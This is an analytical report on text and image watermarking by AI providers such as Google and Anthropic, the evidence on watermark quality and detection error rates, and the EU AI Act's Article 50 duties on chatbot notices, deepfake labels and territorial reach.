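In the largest test, Google sent a random share of Gemini users' queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared how often users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Over about 20 million responses, the watermarked model's share of thumbs-up was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

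Dathathri and colleagues also ran a smaller, more controlled test. Human raters compared marked and unmarked answers from an earlier Gemma model side by side for 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference on grammar and coherence, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. This is better evidence than the clicks, because raters comparing two answers can notice differences that wouldn't lead a user to press a button. But Google ran both tests on its own product, and the model in the second was small by today's standards.

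In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University added an independent check. For each of 500 open-ended prompts, they generated one answer with the watermark and two without it, using a different random starting point for the second unmarked answer to measure how much ordinary runs differ. The watermark changed perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to another model, by 0.3% on both Gemma and Llama. Changing only the starting point changed it by 1.5% on Llama. An AI judge that wasn't told which answers were watermarked rated most pairs as ties. The watermarked answers had an overall win rate of 50.1% on Gemma and 51.5% on Llama, where 50% would mean no preference.

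Their results for code were less clear. They had the models write ten solutions to each of 364 programming problems. On Gemma, 61.8% of the watermarked programs passed their tests, against 61.4% of the unmarked ones. On Llama, the figures were 60.7% and 63.8%. That three-point loss is too large to attribute to chance, and the unmarked comparison run showed no similar loss. A method that leaves the average distribution unchanged should not cause such a loss, and the paper doesn't explain it. The tests covered only two small models, so they don't show whether the loss would appear in a leading one.

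Other researchers are more critical. *WaterSearch* (2025) cites earlier work that found watermarked models did worse at short texts, reasoning and text with few possible wordings. *SoK* (2025), a review of the field, argues that watermarks disrupt the natural flow of writing however developers embed them. Much of this criticism applies best to green lists. The review's example output comes from a green list, and the code study that *WaterSearch* cites found that applying a green list to every token made programs fail more often. *TextSeal* (2026) classes green lists as distorting and SynthID-Text as non-distorting. The evidence that the two-candidate version of SynthID-Text does no measurable harm is therefore fairly good for ordinary prose but mixed for code.

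### Gruber's objection

The technology writer John Gruber does not accept that such tests settle the matter. In *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing*, published on his website Daring Fireball in August 2026, he argues that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing. "He leaped at the chance" and "He jumped at the opportunity", for example, are similar sentences but not the same one. Gruber wants a model to pick the best word every time, within the limits of speed and cost, and finds it offensive that anything other than the user's needs should affect the choice. He argues that a watermark "must make text worse" by definition, because it sometimes makes the model more likely to choose a worse word over its best one.

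He also rejects the Gemini test. If a chatbot names bananas as its second-favourite tropical fruit when pineapple would have been the better word, nobody clicks thumbs-down, so the clicks show only that the text did not get bad enough for users to complain. He thinks Gemini's prose was already second-rate, so a slight decline would have been easy to miss.

Anthropic replies that the choice between "grey" and "overcast" was random before the watermark and is still random now. The key does not introduce words, such as "nubilous", that were not already among the model's candidates. Anthropic adds that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the replies to the criticism that the Code's chairs gave to the news site Euractiv. Kalina Bontcheva, a professor of text analytics at the University of Sheffield, said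 that quality suffers only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the 200-token threshold with major providers. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi, a computer scientist at the University of Pisa, agreed.

An unmarked model draws each word from several candidates and often picks the second or third best. Gruber's argument from definition fails because it assumes that the model always writes its best word. In a given sentence the key may well produce "overcast" where an unmarked run would have produced "grey", but elsewhere it does the opposite just as often. The text would get worse only if the key made worse words more likely on average, and in the two-candidate tournament it does not. Gruber describes the method as a choice between green and red lists, and his argument would be stronger against a method that really used a green list.

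His criticism of the thumbs-up test is fair, but it applies less to the side-by-side ratings, which he does not discuss. Bontcheva's reply is also imperfect. In the two-candidate version, a short text should be harder to detect than a long one but no worse in quality, so the 200-token threshold makes more sense as a limit on detection than as a protection for style.

Two parts of the objection remain unanswered. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm that Claude's watermark is harmless, because the company has published neither its internal tests nor any matched samples of marked and unmarked output. Nemecek and colleagues note that such samples would take few resources to produce. Measurements of quality also can't settle Gruber's objection, on principle, to a tool that serves somebody else's purpose while it writes for him, even in conversations that no one else will read.

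### Missed marks and false alarms

Researchers usually compare detectors by fixing the share of unmarked texts that are wrongly flagged, often at 1%, and then measuring the share of marked texts that are found. At 1%, Nemecek and colleagues' detector found 39% of marked 200-token prose passages on both models, and 56% to 59% of 400-token passages. The Code begins to require a watermark at 200 tokens. Their detector used a simple average of the scores, and one trained on examples, such as the detector Google distributes, can do better.

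Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a large share of flagged texts can be false alarms if few of the texts checked are marked. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and students generated 500 of them with a marked model. A detector that finds 59% of marked texts will flag 295 of those 500, along with 95 of the 9,500 essays that students wrote themselves. Almost a quarter of the flagged essays will therefore be students' own work. A stricter threshold reduces the false alarms but misses more marked texts. Puccetti notes that a provider with heavy traffic may want fewer than one false alarm in a million.

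Real false-alarm rates can also differ from the planned ones. *TANGO* (2026), which introduces a watermark for a different kind of language model, reports that a threshold of 4 flagged none of 500 ordinary texts, but with a sample of that size the true rate could still be as high as 0.74%. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) reports on another experimental watermark, where a detector set to flag 1% of the model's own unmarked output flagged 4.7% of human writing on one model and 2.9% on another. Neither result is for SynthID-Text, but both show that a provider has to test its detector on the kinds of text that people will submit.

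Dathathri and colleagues set their thresholds by testing human-written answers, although SynthID-Text can also use scoring methods with a mathematically guaranteed false-positive rate. *Watermarking* (2026) argues that even a well-measured average error rate is not enough to judge how far to trust the verdict on a particular text. It proposes calibrating detectors separately for different kinds of text and editing, with one limit for wrongly attributing a text to a model and another for wrongly clearing it. Google's detector partly addresses the problem by returning "uncertain" when a score falls between the ranges for watermarked and unwatermarked text.

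Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, asked whether detection results would be good enough for an American court. They generated 30 marked texts with each of three methods. The detectors failed to identify 70% of the texts from the original green-list method, 83% from a variant with one fixed list, and 80% from the public version of SynthID-Text. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%, while the other two flagged none of 237. These figures are too rough to apply to a commercial system, because the samples of marked text were very small, the models were small, and in the SynthID-Text failures the detector returned "uncertain" rather than declaring the text unmarked. But they are right that a court needs a known and stable error rate, and no provider has published one for its deployed detector.

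Results may also differ between languages. Dathathri and colleagues found that SynthID-Text performed consistently across the languages they tested, but Nemecek and colleagues cite evaluations of text watermarks in 11 languages in which both quality and detection varied. No provider has released figures by language for the system it runs.

### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Changing a few words does little to weaken the watermark. In SynthID-Text, each token's scores depend on the four tokens before it, so replacing one token disturbs the scores for that token and the next four, and the detector can still use the rest of the passage. Puccetti cites tests of a related method in which the detector worked on 35-token passages even after random edits had replaced up to half the tokens.

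Rewriting damages the marks much more, because it replaces whole runs of words at once. In a 2025 evaluation that Tamim and Khan summarise, Liang and colleagues tested ten watermarks against 12 kinds of alteration on three models. Detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing. After a single paraphrase by ChatGPT, detection fell below 30% for every method. Tamim and Khan also ran their own test, keeping only paraphrases that stayed close to the original in meaning. Among the texts that the detector had recognised before paraphrasing, 58 of the 59 marked with SynthID-Text lost the mark, as did all 141 marked with the other two methods.

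The 99.8% for untouched text is far higher than the 39% that Nemecek and colleagues found at 200 tokens. The gap probably reflects differences in length, model and detector, so a detection rate means little without the test conditions. Even within Liang and colleagues' study, detection of the green-list watermark after the same alteration was 85.8% on one model and 33.4% on another.

Translation also damages text watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which the watermarks did not survive it, and Anthropic lists it among the reasons a text from Claude may show no mark. Gruber mentions a paper that found a mark persisting from English into German, so translation may not always remove the mark completely.

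After Anthropic's announcement, a tool that its maker said would remove the watermark attracted more than 10,000 endorsements on the software site GitHub within a week, though nobody had published evidence that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that someone who can rewrite text and judge whether it is still good can, in principle, always remove the watermark. The watermark therefore works better against careless users than against people who deliberately deceive.

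Making a watermark robust to small edits also makes forgery easier, because someone can take a harmless marked text, change a few words so that it becomes defamatory or dangerous, and pass it off as the AI company's output. Puccetti describes this as the central trade-off for text. Signed metadata resists forgery because any change breaks the signature, but it is easy to remove. Using both does not fully solve the problem, since a forger can delete the metadata and then edit the marked words. The two can also contradict each other after an edit, and the Code doesn't specify which a reader should believe.

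### What a detected mark proves

If Claude's watermark turns up in a long passage, Claude very probably chose many of the words. The mark does not show whose ideas they express, because someone may have asked Claude for the whole text or had it heavily revise their own draft. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, writes, "It cannot distinguish whether AI edited, wrote, or simply checked the grammar."

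When Claude makes only light corrections to a text, such as fixing commas, the watermark leaves hardly any trace because nearly every word is still the author's. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so Anthropic's watermark covers translations even though the Commission's Guidelines exempt them from marking. A press officer who writes a statement in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English will publish a marked text. A journalist who copies a long quotation from a marked document may also publish marked text.

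The mark also does not identify the user. The published version of SynthID-Text carries no message, and Anthropic says that neither the watermark nor its key contains anything about a person, an organisation or a conversation. However, a company could give each customer a separate key and trace a text by finding which key matches it, without adding anything else to the text. Nemecek and colleagues point out that no external test could detect this. They found no evidence that Anthropic does it, but only an independent audit of its keys could rule it out.

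A missing mark proves even less. A person may have written the text, or it may be too short, too factual or too heavily edited to carry a detectable mark. It may also come from a model without a watermark, or from another company's model, whose key Anthropic's detector doesn't have. Six of Anthropic's older models may also fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control how random the output is.

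Anyone can use Anthropic's free tool to check a file for signed metadata, but the company's text detector is in private preview, open to the kinds of expert users that the Code provides for and to some business customers. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, noted on 20 November that most people still could not test a text. One reason for caution is that a leaked key would make the watermark much easier to forge. But researchers have designed text watermarks that anyone can verify with a public key and nobody can forge with it, so Anthropic's control over detection is partly a choice. As long as that control continues, a writer whom the detector wrongly implicates can challenge the result only through Anthropic.

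## Notices to chatbot users and visible labels

Few people will ever run a text through a detector, so most will encounter Article 50 as a notice at the top of a chat window or a small "AI" label in the corner of a picture. The provider is responsible for the notice and the deployer for the label.

### Chatbots

The notice duty applies to AI systems that exchange information directly with people, such as chatbots, voice assistants and humanoid robots. It doesn't cover spam filters, recommendation feeds or autocomplete, because people don't converse with them. If a customer service employee drafts a reply with AI, checks it and sends it, the customer is dealing with the employee and needs no notice. But a company can't avoid the notice just by having staff who could step in.

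A provider can leave the notice out if it would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" that they are dealing with AI, a standard that comes from EU consumer law. Under the European Commission's two-step approach, the provider first identifies the system's likely users, including people it did not aim at, and then asks whether an average member of that audience would realise it is AI. The exception applies only if almost no doubt remains. A coding assistant open only to professional developers or a computer-controlled character in a single-player game can qualify. A chatbot that anyone can open generally can't, because its users may include children, elderly people and others who would find it less obvious that they are dealing with AI.

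On this reading, the Californian company needs a notice even for customers who subscribed because they wanted an AI chatbot. That is stricter than the Act's wording, which takes account of the circumstances of use, and a court might well find it obvious to these customers that they are dealing with an AI. Few companies will want to test this in court when they can add one line of text instead.

One prominent notice before the first exchange, such as "You are interacting with an AI system", is usually enough. On the telephone, the notice must be spoken; a tone alone does not suffice. The European Commission also rejects notices that appear only in the terms and conditions, vague words such as "assistant", and general statements that a website's services use AI. Reminders during the conversation will probably be needed for riskier uses, including companion apps to which users may become attached,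 chatbots for children, and chatbots that give financial, legal or health advice. Any chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI system when a user asks or seems confused.

The Act exempts systems that the law authorises to fight crime, such as an AI undercover agent. A police chatbot that the public uses to report crimes still needs a notice.

### Agents that contact other people

When an AI agent phones a restaurant to book a table, the European Commission expects it to tell the staff that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. The provider often cannot know whom its customers' agents will contact, so it must design the agents to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to reach a person. An agent must also identify itself to the person who instructed it, at the start of each new interaction and at key steps such as asking for authorisation or reporting back.

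The duty to name the customer has weak support in the Act. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and the Commission added the naming duty in its Guidelines for accountability. A provider that discloses only that the agent is an AI could therefore defend itself on the wording of the Act, though it would be departing from the Guidelines. Some customers will have good reasons to object to being named. For example, someone who sends an agent to ask about the price of a house may not want the seller to know who is interested.

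### What counts as a deepfake

The European Commission divides the Act's definition of a deepfake into four conditions, all of which an AI-generated or altered image, recording or video must meet:

1. It closely resembles its subject, though it need not be identical.
2. The subject exists, or could plausibly exist or have existed.
3. The subject is a person, an object, a place, an event or an "entity", which here means an animal or other living thing.
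4. The content would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person who sees or hears it.

The second condition goes beyond the wording of the Act, which refers only to "existing" persons and things. The Commission considers that a photorealistic portrait of an invented customer can be a deepfake, because invented people can deceive viewers as effectively as copies of real ones. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better than its wording, and an advertiser that uses synthetic models could challenge it in court. An image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not a deepfake on any reading.

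The fourth condition does not depend on intention to deceive. It is also stricter than the test for chatbots, because the deployer can't rely on what an average viewer would think. If children or people with little knowledge of AI are likely to see a video, it may be enough that the video would fool them. The deployer need only consider the audience it can reasonably foresee, so a company that shows a video only to subscribers does not have to assume that everyone will see it.

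The online shop that placed its handbag on an AI-generated beach probably needs no label, even though the provider should mark the picture. The European Commission accepts artificial backgrounds in advertisements if they do not mislead buyers about the product. If the shop had used AI to generate the bag and the leather looked better than it really is, the picture would need a label.

### Art, satire and fiction

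A lighter rule applies to deepfakes in works that are evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional, such as a film with an actor digitally made to look younger or a mocking picture of a politician. The deployer must still disclose the deepfake, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. The European Commission's Code allows a label beside the frame of an online video, or a note on a cinema ticket, exhibition leaflet or disc packaging.

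The lighter rule applies only if the audience can recognise the work for what it is. If a work both informs and entertains, the European Commission treats it as informative and requires the ordinary label. A synthetic influencer who merely demonstrates a sponsored product does not qualify. The Code mentions opening and closing credits as places for a disclosure, but it also requires disclosure by the audience's first exposure. Orrick concludes that closing credits alone are not enough, which is the safer reading.

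### Icons and placement

The European Commission's Code provides three free icons for deployers. One has only the letters "AI", and the other two add the word "GENERATED" or "MODIFIED". Signatories can design their own label instead if its main element is the capital letters "AI". The letters must be the English ones unless a national language law prevents this.

| Content | Placement under the Code |
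|---|---|
| Image | On the picture and clear of other elements, for example in the top right corner |
| Video | At the beginning, after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible |
| Audio | A short spoken disclaimer at the beginning, with reminders in long or live recordings where appropriate, and a visible label if the device has a screen |
| Text | At the top, near the headline, or in publication details that precede the text |

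The label must be part of the content or appear on top of it, and it must stay there long enough for people to notice. Repeating the label during a video informs viewers who join late or see only a clip. For deepfakes that a company uses only internally, such as in a training video, the label can appear in the surrounding software or in the room where the deepfake is shown.

Even a robust invisible watermark cannot replace the visible label, because the label has to reach people who have no reason to suspect the content is AI-generated and would not use a detector. The Code encourages but does not require providers to offer their customers a function for adding visible labels.

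### Text that an editor has checked

The labelling rule for text is much narrower than the one for deepfakes. A deployer must label AI-generated text only if it publishes the text to inform the public on a matter of public interest and no human has properly checked it.

According to the European Commission, text counts as published when a fairly large and open-ended group of readers can get it, whether or not they pay, so internal memos and private letters do not count. Matters of public interest include politics, health, the environment, consumer safety and finance. A newspaper's AI summary of an article about a town council needs a label unless someone reviews it, and so does a listed company's AI-written report to investors. Fantasy novels and ordinary product descriptions do not need one. A news summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who asked for it does not need one either, so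 the Californian company can let its chatbot answer questions about an election without labelling every answer.

The exemption has two conditions. First, the text must go through human review or editorial control. Someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance and, at a minimum, check the facts. The Commission does not accept a spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system. If the newspaper has AI rewrite the article after the editor has approved it, the exemption lapses.

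Second, a person or organisation must hold editorial responsibility, and its contact details must be easy to find. As the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026) notes, media companies that sign the Code can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must adopt a policy that names whoever is responsible and describes the review process. They need not document the review of each text, which will make the exemption hard to police. If an authority suspects that nobody read an article before publication, there may be no record to check, even where the signatory has a sound policy.

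Suppose the Hamburg newspaper has the chatbot write a 600-word report on a harbour extension. An editor checks every fact, changes two sentences and publishes it. The report needs no label, but it probably still carries the chatbot's watermark, because the provider must mark the text even when the newspaper is exempt from labelling it. A rival with access to the detector might find the watermark and accuse the newspaper of hiding its use of AI, although the newspaper has complied with the Act. If the report came with a lifelike AI picture of the finished harbour, the picture could still need a label, because the editorial exemption covers only text.

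The Guidelines exempt faithful translations from marking, but the European Commission gives a human-reviewed AI translation as an example of text that qualifies for the editorial exemption from labelling. This implies that an unreviewed AI translation of a reporter's article on the harbour would need a label, even though the provider of the translation tool had no duty to mark it.

### Platforms that carry other people's content

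A social network that only hosts posts has no duty under Article 50 to mark or label them. The European Commission strongly encourages such platforms to preserve marks and labels others have added, and to help users recognise AI content. Private individuals also need not label deepfakes they post for fun, so a deepfake can spread widely without anyone having a duty under the AI Act to label it.

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, partly fills this gap. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. One measure it lists is prominently labelling deceptively realistic images, audio and video, whether made with AI or ordinary editing software. Labelling is only one of several possible measures, so a platform does not necessarily have to label every such item.

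The newspaper can meet its own duty on a platform by using the platform's labelling tool, as long as the resulting label is clear. It remains responsible if the label is missing. A platform has its own duties under Article 50 when it offers an image generator, which can make it a provider, or uses AI to make its own advertisements, which makes it a deployer.

### The effect of labels on readers

Before publishing the icons, the European Commission had several designs tested on people in a number of member states. The tests measured whether people noticed, understood and trusted the icons, and how authentic the content seemed. People noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. According to the Commission, adding a text label to the basic icon improved its results on every measure (PPC Land, *EU publishes free AI labelling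 icons ahead of August 2026 deadline*).

The Commission gave no sample sizes or scores with these results. It promised to release the findings and the method but does not appear to have done so yet. The Code only encourages signatories to add the word, so the bare "AI" icon is enough, even though it did worse in the Commission's tests.

An experiment with 911 people offers some independent support for labels. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), researchers randomly assigned participants to one of ten label designs or to a control group, and asked them to judge social media posts. The designs differed in tone, colour, icon, position and amount of detail. Labels significantly increased people's belief that AI had generated or edited the content. People's trust in the labels varied significantly with the design, which is a reason for caution about letting companies design their own, as the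 Code does.

True and false news stories can both appear with AI-generated images or real photographs, so readers can't tell whether a story is true just from knowing that AI made its picture. Researchers at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, surveyed more than 1,300 people in the United States and Europe to see whether a label on a picture affects belief in the text beside it. They showed participants simulated news posts that combined a true or false text with either a real image or a labelled AI image. The Commission's tests of its icons did not measure the effect of labels on belief in the accompanying text, or whether people would share the content.

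Labels may also affect how people see unlabelled content. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, warned the working group on the Code that readers might take a missing label as a sign of human work. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, designed an experiment to test whether seeing labelled images changes how authentic unlabelled ones seem. Under Article 50, a missing label is not a good reason to assume human work, because an unlabelled item may be an AI article that an editor has checked, a deepfake from a private individual, or an AI picture that does not meet the definition of a deepfake. People who learn to look for the icon may therefore be more easily misled when it is absent.

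### What falls on the provider and what on its customers

In the table, the provider is an AI company outside the EU and the deployer is its customer in the EU.

| Situation | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A shop puts the company's ready-made chatbot on its website | Builds in the notice | No duty under Article 50(1) |
| A travel agency's AI agent phones a hotel | Designs the agent to identify itself | No duty under Article 50(1) |
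| A newspaper publishes a lifelike AI picture of a minister | Marks the picture | Labels the picture |
| A newspaper publishes an AI-written political report after proper review | Marks the text | No label needed |
| A newspaper publishes the same report without review | Marks the text | Labels the text |
| A newspaper publishes an unreviewed AI translation of its own political report | No mark needed under the Guidelines | Labels the text, as the Guidelines imply |

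The AI company does not have to check whether its customers label what they publish, and it is not liable under Article 50(4) if they don't. It has to label content only when it is the deployer, for example when it makes a deepfake for its own advertising in Europe. A customer that becomes a provider by modifying the chatbot and offering it under its own name must supply the notice itself.

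## Which companies outside the EU are covered

A company with no office, staff or servers in the EU can still have duties under Article 50 of the AI Act. Article 2 sets the Act's scope, and two points in its first paragraph, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, cover foreign companies. Point (a) covers providers that place an AI system on the EU market or put one into service there, wherever they are based. Point (c) covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people inside the EU use their system's output.

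The Californian company falls under point (a) because it sells subscriptions in Europe. Point (c), which is much harder to apply, matters to companies that have stayed out of the European market, sometimes on purpose.

### Selling in Europe

A system is on the EU market if a company supplies it there "in the course of a commercial activity", so a free chatbot that a company runs to attract customers counts. The Act's definitions do not mention servers, so running the chatbot from a data centre in Virginia makes no difference.

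Under the EU's general market surveillance rules, which also apply to AI systems, an online offer counts as being on the EU market only if the seller targets users in the EU. Prices in euros, a Polish version or a sign-up form that accepts French addresses would suggest targeting, but it is not enough that people in the EU can open the website. An American service that accepts only American customers is therefore probably outside point (a), even if a few Europeans gain access by disguising their location.

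A Californian company that provides a chatbot cannot pass its duties under Article 50 of the AI Act to a European reseller. A Dutch firm that sells the chatbot under the Californian company's name is an importer or a distributor. The Act covers both, but Article 50 imposes duties only on providers and deployers.

### Output that travels to Europe

In recital 22, the legislators explained that point (c) is meant to stop firms from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. A firm in the EU could otherwise send data to a contractor abroad, who would do the work with a high-risk AI system and return the results without the system ever entering the EU. The legislators therefore extended the Act to foreign providers and deployers to the extent that the output is intended for use in the EU, but they did not specify whose intention counts.

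Recital 22 of the AI Act refers to output intended for use in the EU, but Article 2(1)(c) requires only that the output is used there. A recital can help a court interpret an article but cannot change it. Without the recital, point (c) would cover nearly every image generator in the world, since a picture from any of them can end up on a phone in Germany.

The European Commission takes a position between the two in its Guidelines. A provider that has not put its system on the EU market should not come under Article 50 solely because of "incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use" in the EU. The law firm Mishcon de Reya includes territorial reach among the matters the Commission clarified after its May draft (*What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers*, 2026).

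Only one of the three adjectives needs to apply, because the Commission joined them with "or". On a literal reading, a provider could escape the Act by adding one sentence to its terms of use that forbids customers to use the output in Europe, even if it knew that thousands of them ignored the ban. Authorities can counter this by pointing to the word "alone". If a provider does nothing to enforce its ban and can see steady European use in its own traffic, the case involves more than unauthorised use.

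The European Commission also says that even where the limit protects a provider, authorities keep their powers to consider the output non-compliant with the Act. This is hard to interpret if the provider had no duty to mark the output. Mishcon de Reya treats the limit as subject to the authority's own assessment, which is the more sensible reading. If a provider believes that European use of its system is incidental, the authority can examine the facts and disagree.

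Foreign deployers get less protection. On the European Commission's reading, they must label deepfakes and text on matters of public interest if they foresee that people will use the output in the EU. The Commission treats posting a deepfake on the globally accessible internet as foreseeing its use in the EU. Only content that reaches Europe through channels the deployer could not foresee or control is exempt. A car dealer in Kansas who puts an AI-generated video of a celebrity on a public website would therefore have to label it under EU law, even with no European customers. This goes well beyond output "intended" for the EU, and it would be the easiest part of the Commission's reading to challenge in court.

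Point (c) can also apply to the notice duty. Suppose an AI agent sold only in the United States phones a hotel in Paris to book a room for an American tourist. The conversation takes place partly in France, and the maker of an agent that books travel can foresee such calls. The maker should therefore design the agent to tell the receptionist that it is an AI, as the Californian company would have to.

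Point (c) also has a drafting problem. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a system on the market, meaning the EU market, or puts it into service. A company that never supplies its system in the EU would then not be a provider, and point (c) would have no providers to cover. The legislators cannot have meant this. In another paragraph of Article 2, they exempted systems that are not on the EU market and whose output is used in the EU only for military, defence or national security purposes, and that exemption would be pointless if the Act did not otherwise cover such systems. A court could also read the words "in the Union" in the definition of "putting into service" as limiting only a company's own use of its system, so that supplying a customer anywhere would count. Still, a company contesting a fine under point (c) would probably start with the definition of a provider.

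### A picture for a user in Ohio

Suppose a florist in Ohio asks a Californian company's chatbot for a picture of tulips and prints it on a flyer. The AI Act covers the company because it sells the same chatbot in the EU. The central legal question about costs outside the EU is whether Article 50(2) requires the company to mark the florist's picture.

The wording of Article 50(2) favours a duty to mark. It requires providers to ensure that "the outputs of the AI system" carry marks, and it does not distinguish between outputs by who asked for them or where. The legislators could have added a similar limit, since in point (c) they made the Act's reach depend on where people use the output.

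The Guidelines give this reading some support. The European Commission wants everyone exposed to a system's outputs to be informed, "irrespective of who the deployers or other users of the system are". It qualifies this with the phrases "in scope" and "as placed on the market", which could support the opposite view. Its limit on incidental use is stronger evidence for this reading, because the limit protects only providers whose systems are not on the EU market. If the florist's picture appeared in Munich, the Californian company could not rely on that limit.

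Signatories to the Code also accept a broadly worded duty. Under the European Commission's text, they undertake to mark the output of systems "which they place on the market or put into service in the Union". This territorial condition applies to the system, not the content.

The case against a duty starts from the Act's purpose, which Article 1 defines as improving the EU's internal market and protecting people against the harmful effects of AI systems "in the Union". Article 1 also provides for rules on placing systems on the market, putting them into service and using them in the Union. The Act covers people affected by AI only if they are in the EU, and a flyer on a counter in Ohio does not affect them.

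The broad reading also produces odd results. An American competitor that never sold in Europe could leave an identical flyer unmarked. If that competitor then sold one subscription in Portugal, it would have to mark every picture it made for Americans.

EU product law supports the same reading. The European Commission refers readers to its Blue Guide, a handbook on product rules, for the meaning of "placing on the market". Under those rules, the concept applies to each individual item, not to a type of product. A toaster made for the American market need not meet EU rules merely because its maker also sells the same model in France. By analogy, the company's service to the florist would not be on the EU market, although its service to a customer in Lyon would. The analogy is imperfect because a hosted chatbot does not come in separate items, and both customers may be using the same program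 on the same server.

The Code's rule on detectors is weaker evidence against a worldwide marking duty than it first appears. The rule lets signatories make detectors available "in the Union", so opponents of a worldwide duty can also argue that marks would do little good in places where nobody can check them. But the Code is voluntary, and the Act sets no territorial limit on detection. The phrase also suggests that the drafters included a territorial limit where they wanted one, and they included none for marks.

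The Court of Justice decided a comparable question in 2019, when the French data protection authority wanted Google to remove certain links to personal information from every version of its search engine worldwide. The Court held that EU law did not require this, partly because nothing in the wording showed that the legislators meant the right to removal to apply outside the EU. It added that EU law did not forbid worldwide removal. If the Court took the same approach to Article 50(2), the lack of any wording about territory would count against a worldwide duty. However, Google could show different results to users in different countries, whereas an image generated outside the EU can be sent into it almost immediately.

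Anthropic, an interested party, seems to favour the narrower view, though it does not argue for it. It describes the rule as one for "AI providers serving its market" and says it is still evaluating ways to limit its text watermark by region, which it would have no reason to do if it believed the Act required marks everywhere. Mishcon de Reya discusses territorial reach only for companies outside the EU and does not consider what a company that sells in the EU must do for users elsewhere.

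The European Commission does not expressly answer the question in its passages on scope and marking. Only the Court of Justice can settle it, and that will probably take a while, because Article 50 has applied for only four months and a case usually takes more than a year at the Court alone.

The narrower reading is probably the better one, though not by much. It fits the purpose of the Act and avoids the absurd result of the single Portuguese subscription. But it would give the Californian company only limited help, because the limit would depend on where people use the output, not where the customer lives. An engineer in Ohio may be writing a report for the Munich office, and the florist may put the tulip picture on a public website. The company knows roughly where its customers are, but it cannot see where their pictures and texts go next. If it switched off marking for every American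 address, it would leave unmarked some output that the Act covers even on the narrower reading.

The company could try to separate the two markets by offering one product in Europe and another in America. Even on the broad reading, Article 50(2) would then apply only to the system on sale in Europe. But the Act has no rule for deciding when two versions count as separate systems. Two products with different models and interfaces would surely be two systems, while a single chatbot whose marking setting depends on the customer's country looks more like one.

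The notice duty raises this problem much less, because the notice appears to the person using the chatbot. The company can therefore show it only to users in the EU.

### Firms that build on someone else's model

Many firms that sell AI products in Europe have never trained a model and instead pay for access to one through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. Article 50 applies to AI systems, so it covers these firms, as the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026) points out, but not a company that only trained the model.

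| Arrangement | Who must mark the output | Duty of the upstream company |
|---|---|---|
| A firm uses a finished AI product unchanged, even as part of its own workflow | The company that sells the product | The same |
| A firm builds its own app on a model it reaches through an API | The app firm | None directly |
| A firm retrains a finished product and offers it under its own name | The firm, for the new system | Stays responsible for the original |
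| A firm puts its own name on a finished product without changing it | Unclear, but probably the firm | Stays responsible for what it sells itself |
| A firm runs a downloaded model behind its own chat service | The firm | None directly, if it published only the model |

It is unclear whether a firm that rebrands an AI system counts as its provider, because a provider must have developed the system or had it developed. A firm that buys a finished chatbot and changes only the logo has arguably done neither. For high-risk systems, the legislators closed this gap by making whoever puts their name on the product its provider, but they wrote no such rule for Article 50. Relying on the gap would still be unwise, since customers see only the rebranding firm's name and an authority would go to that firm first.

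It can also be unclear whether a firm becomes a provider by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further on new material. The European Commission's example of a firm that becomes a provider involves both new training data and a new name. A firm that builds a rented model into its own product is the provider of that product, whether or not it fine-tunes the model. A firm that fine-tunes a finished chatbot only for its staff and keeps the original name is not clearly a provider under the definition.

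The firm that must mark the output often cannot do so by itself. The best text watermarks are added while the model generates the text. When an app firm uses a model through an API, this happens on the model company's servers, and the app firm receives only the finished text. It can sign the metadata of any file it creates, but it needs the model company's help to put an equally good watermark in a chat reply. Without that help, it has to run the text through a second program that rewrites it with a watermark, which costs extra and may change the wording.

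The European Commission lets the app firm rely on marks that the model company or a specialised supplier adds. Under the Code it can also rely on the supplier's detector, test results and documentation. But it remains responsible if the marks are inadequate. *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, describes how three competent suppliers in a chain may each assume that another is handling the marking, and discover the problem only when an authority complains.

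A model company in Seattle may have no obligations under Article 50 and still face demands from European customers who cannot comply without its help. DLA Piper reports that buyers of AI products often want contract terms on marking, preserving metadata and access to detection tools. Some also want the right to audit the supplier, and its cooperation if a regulator investigates. If a supplier refuses, its customers can move to one that marks its output. This commercial pressure exists only because the customers have a legal duty, so a fair account of the rules' costs has to include it.

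The Act also puts some pressure on makers of general-purpose models. They must give firms that build on their models documentation to help those firms comply with the Act, though many open-source models are exempt. Makers of the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also reduce that risk. The European Commission suggests building marks into the model, where appropriate, as one way to help meet this duty, but a company could choose different measures.

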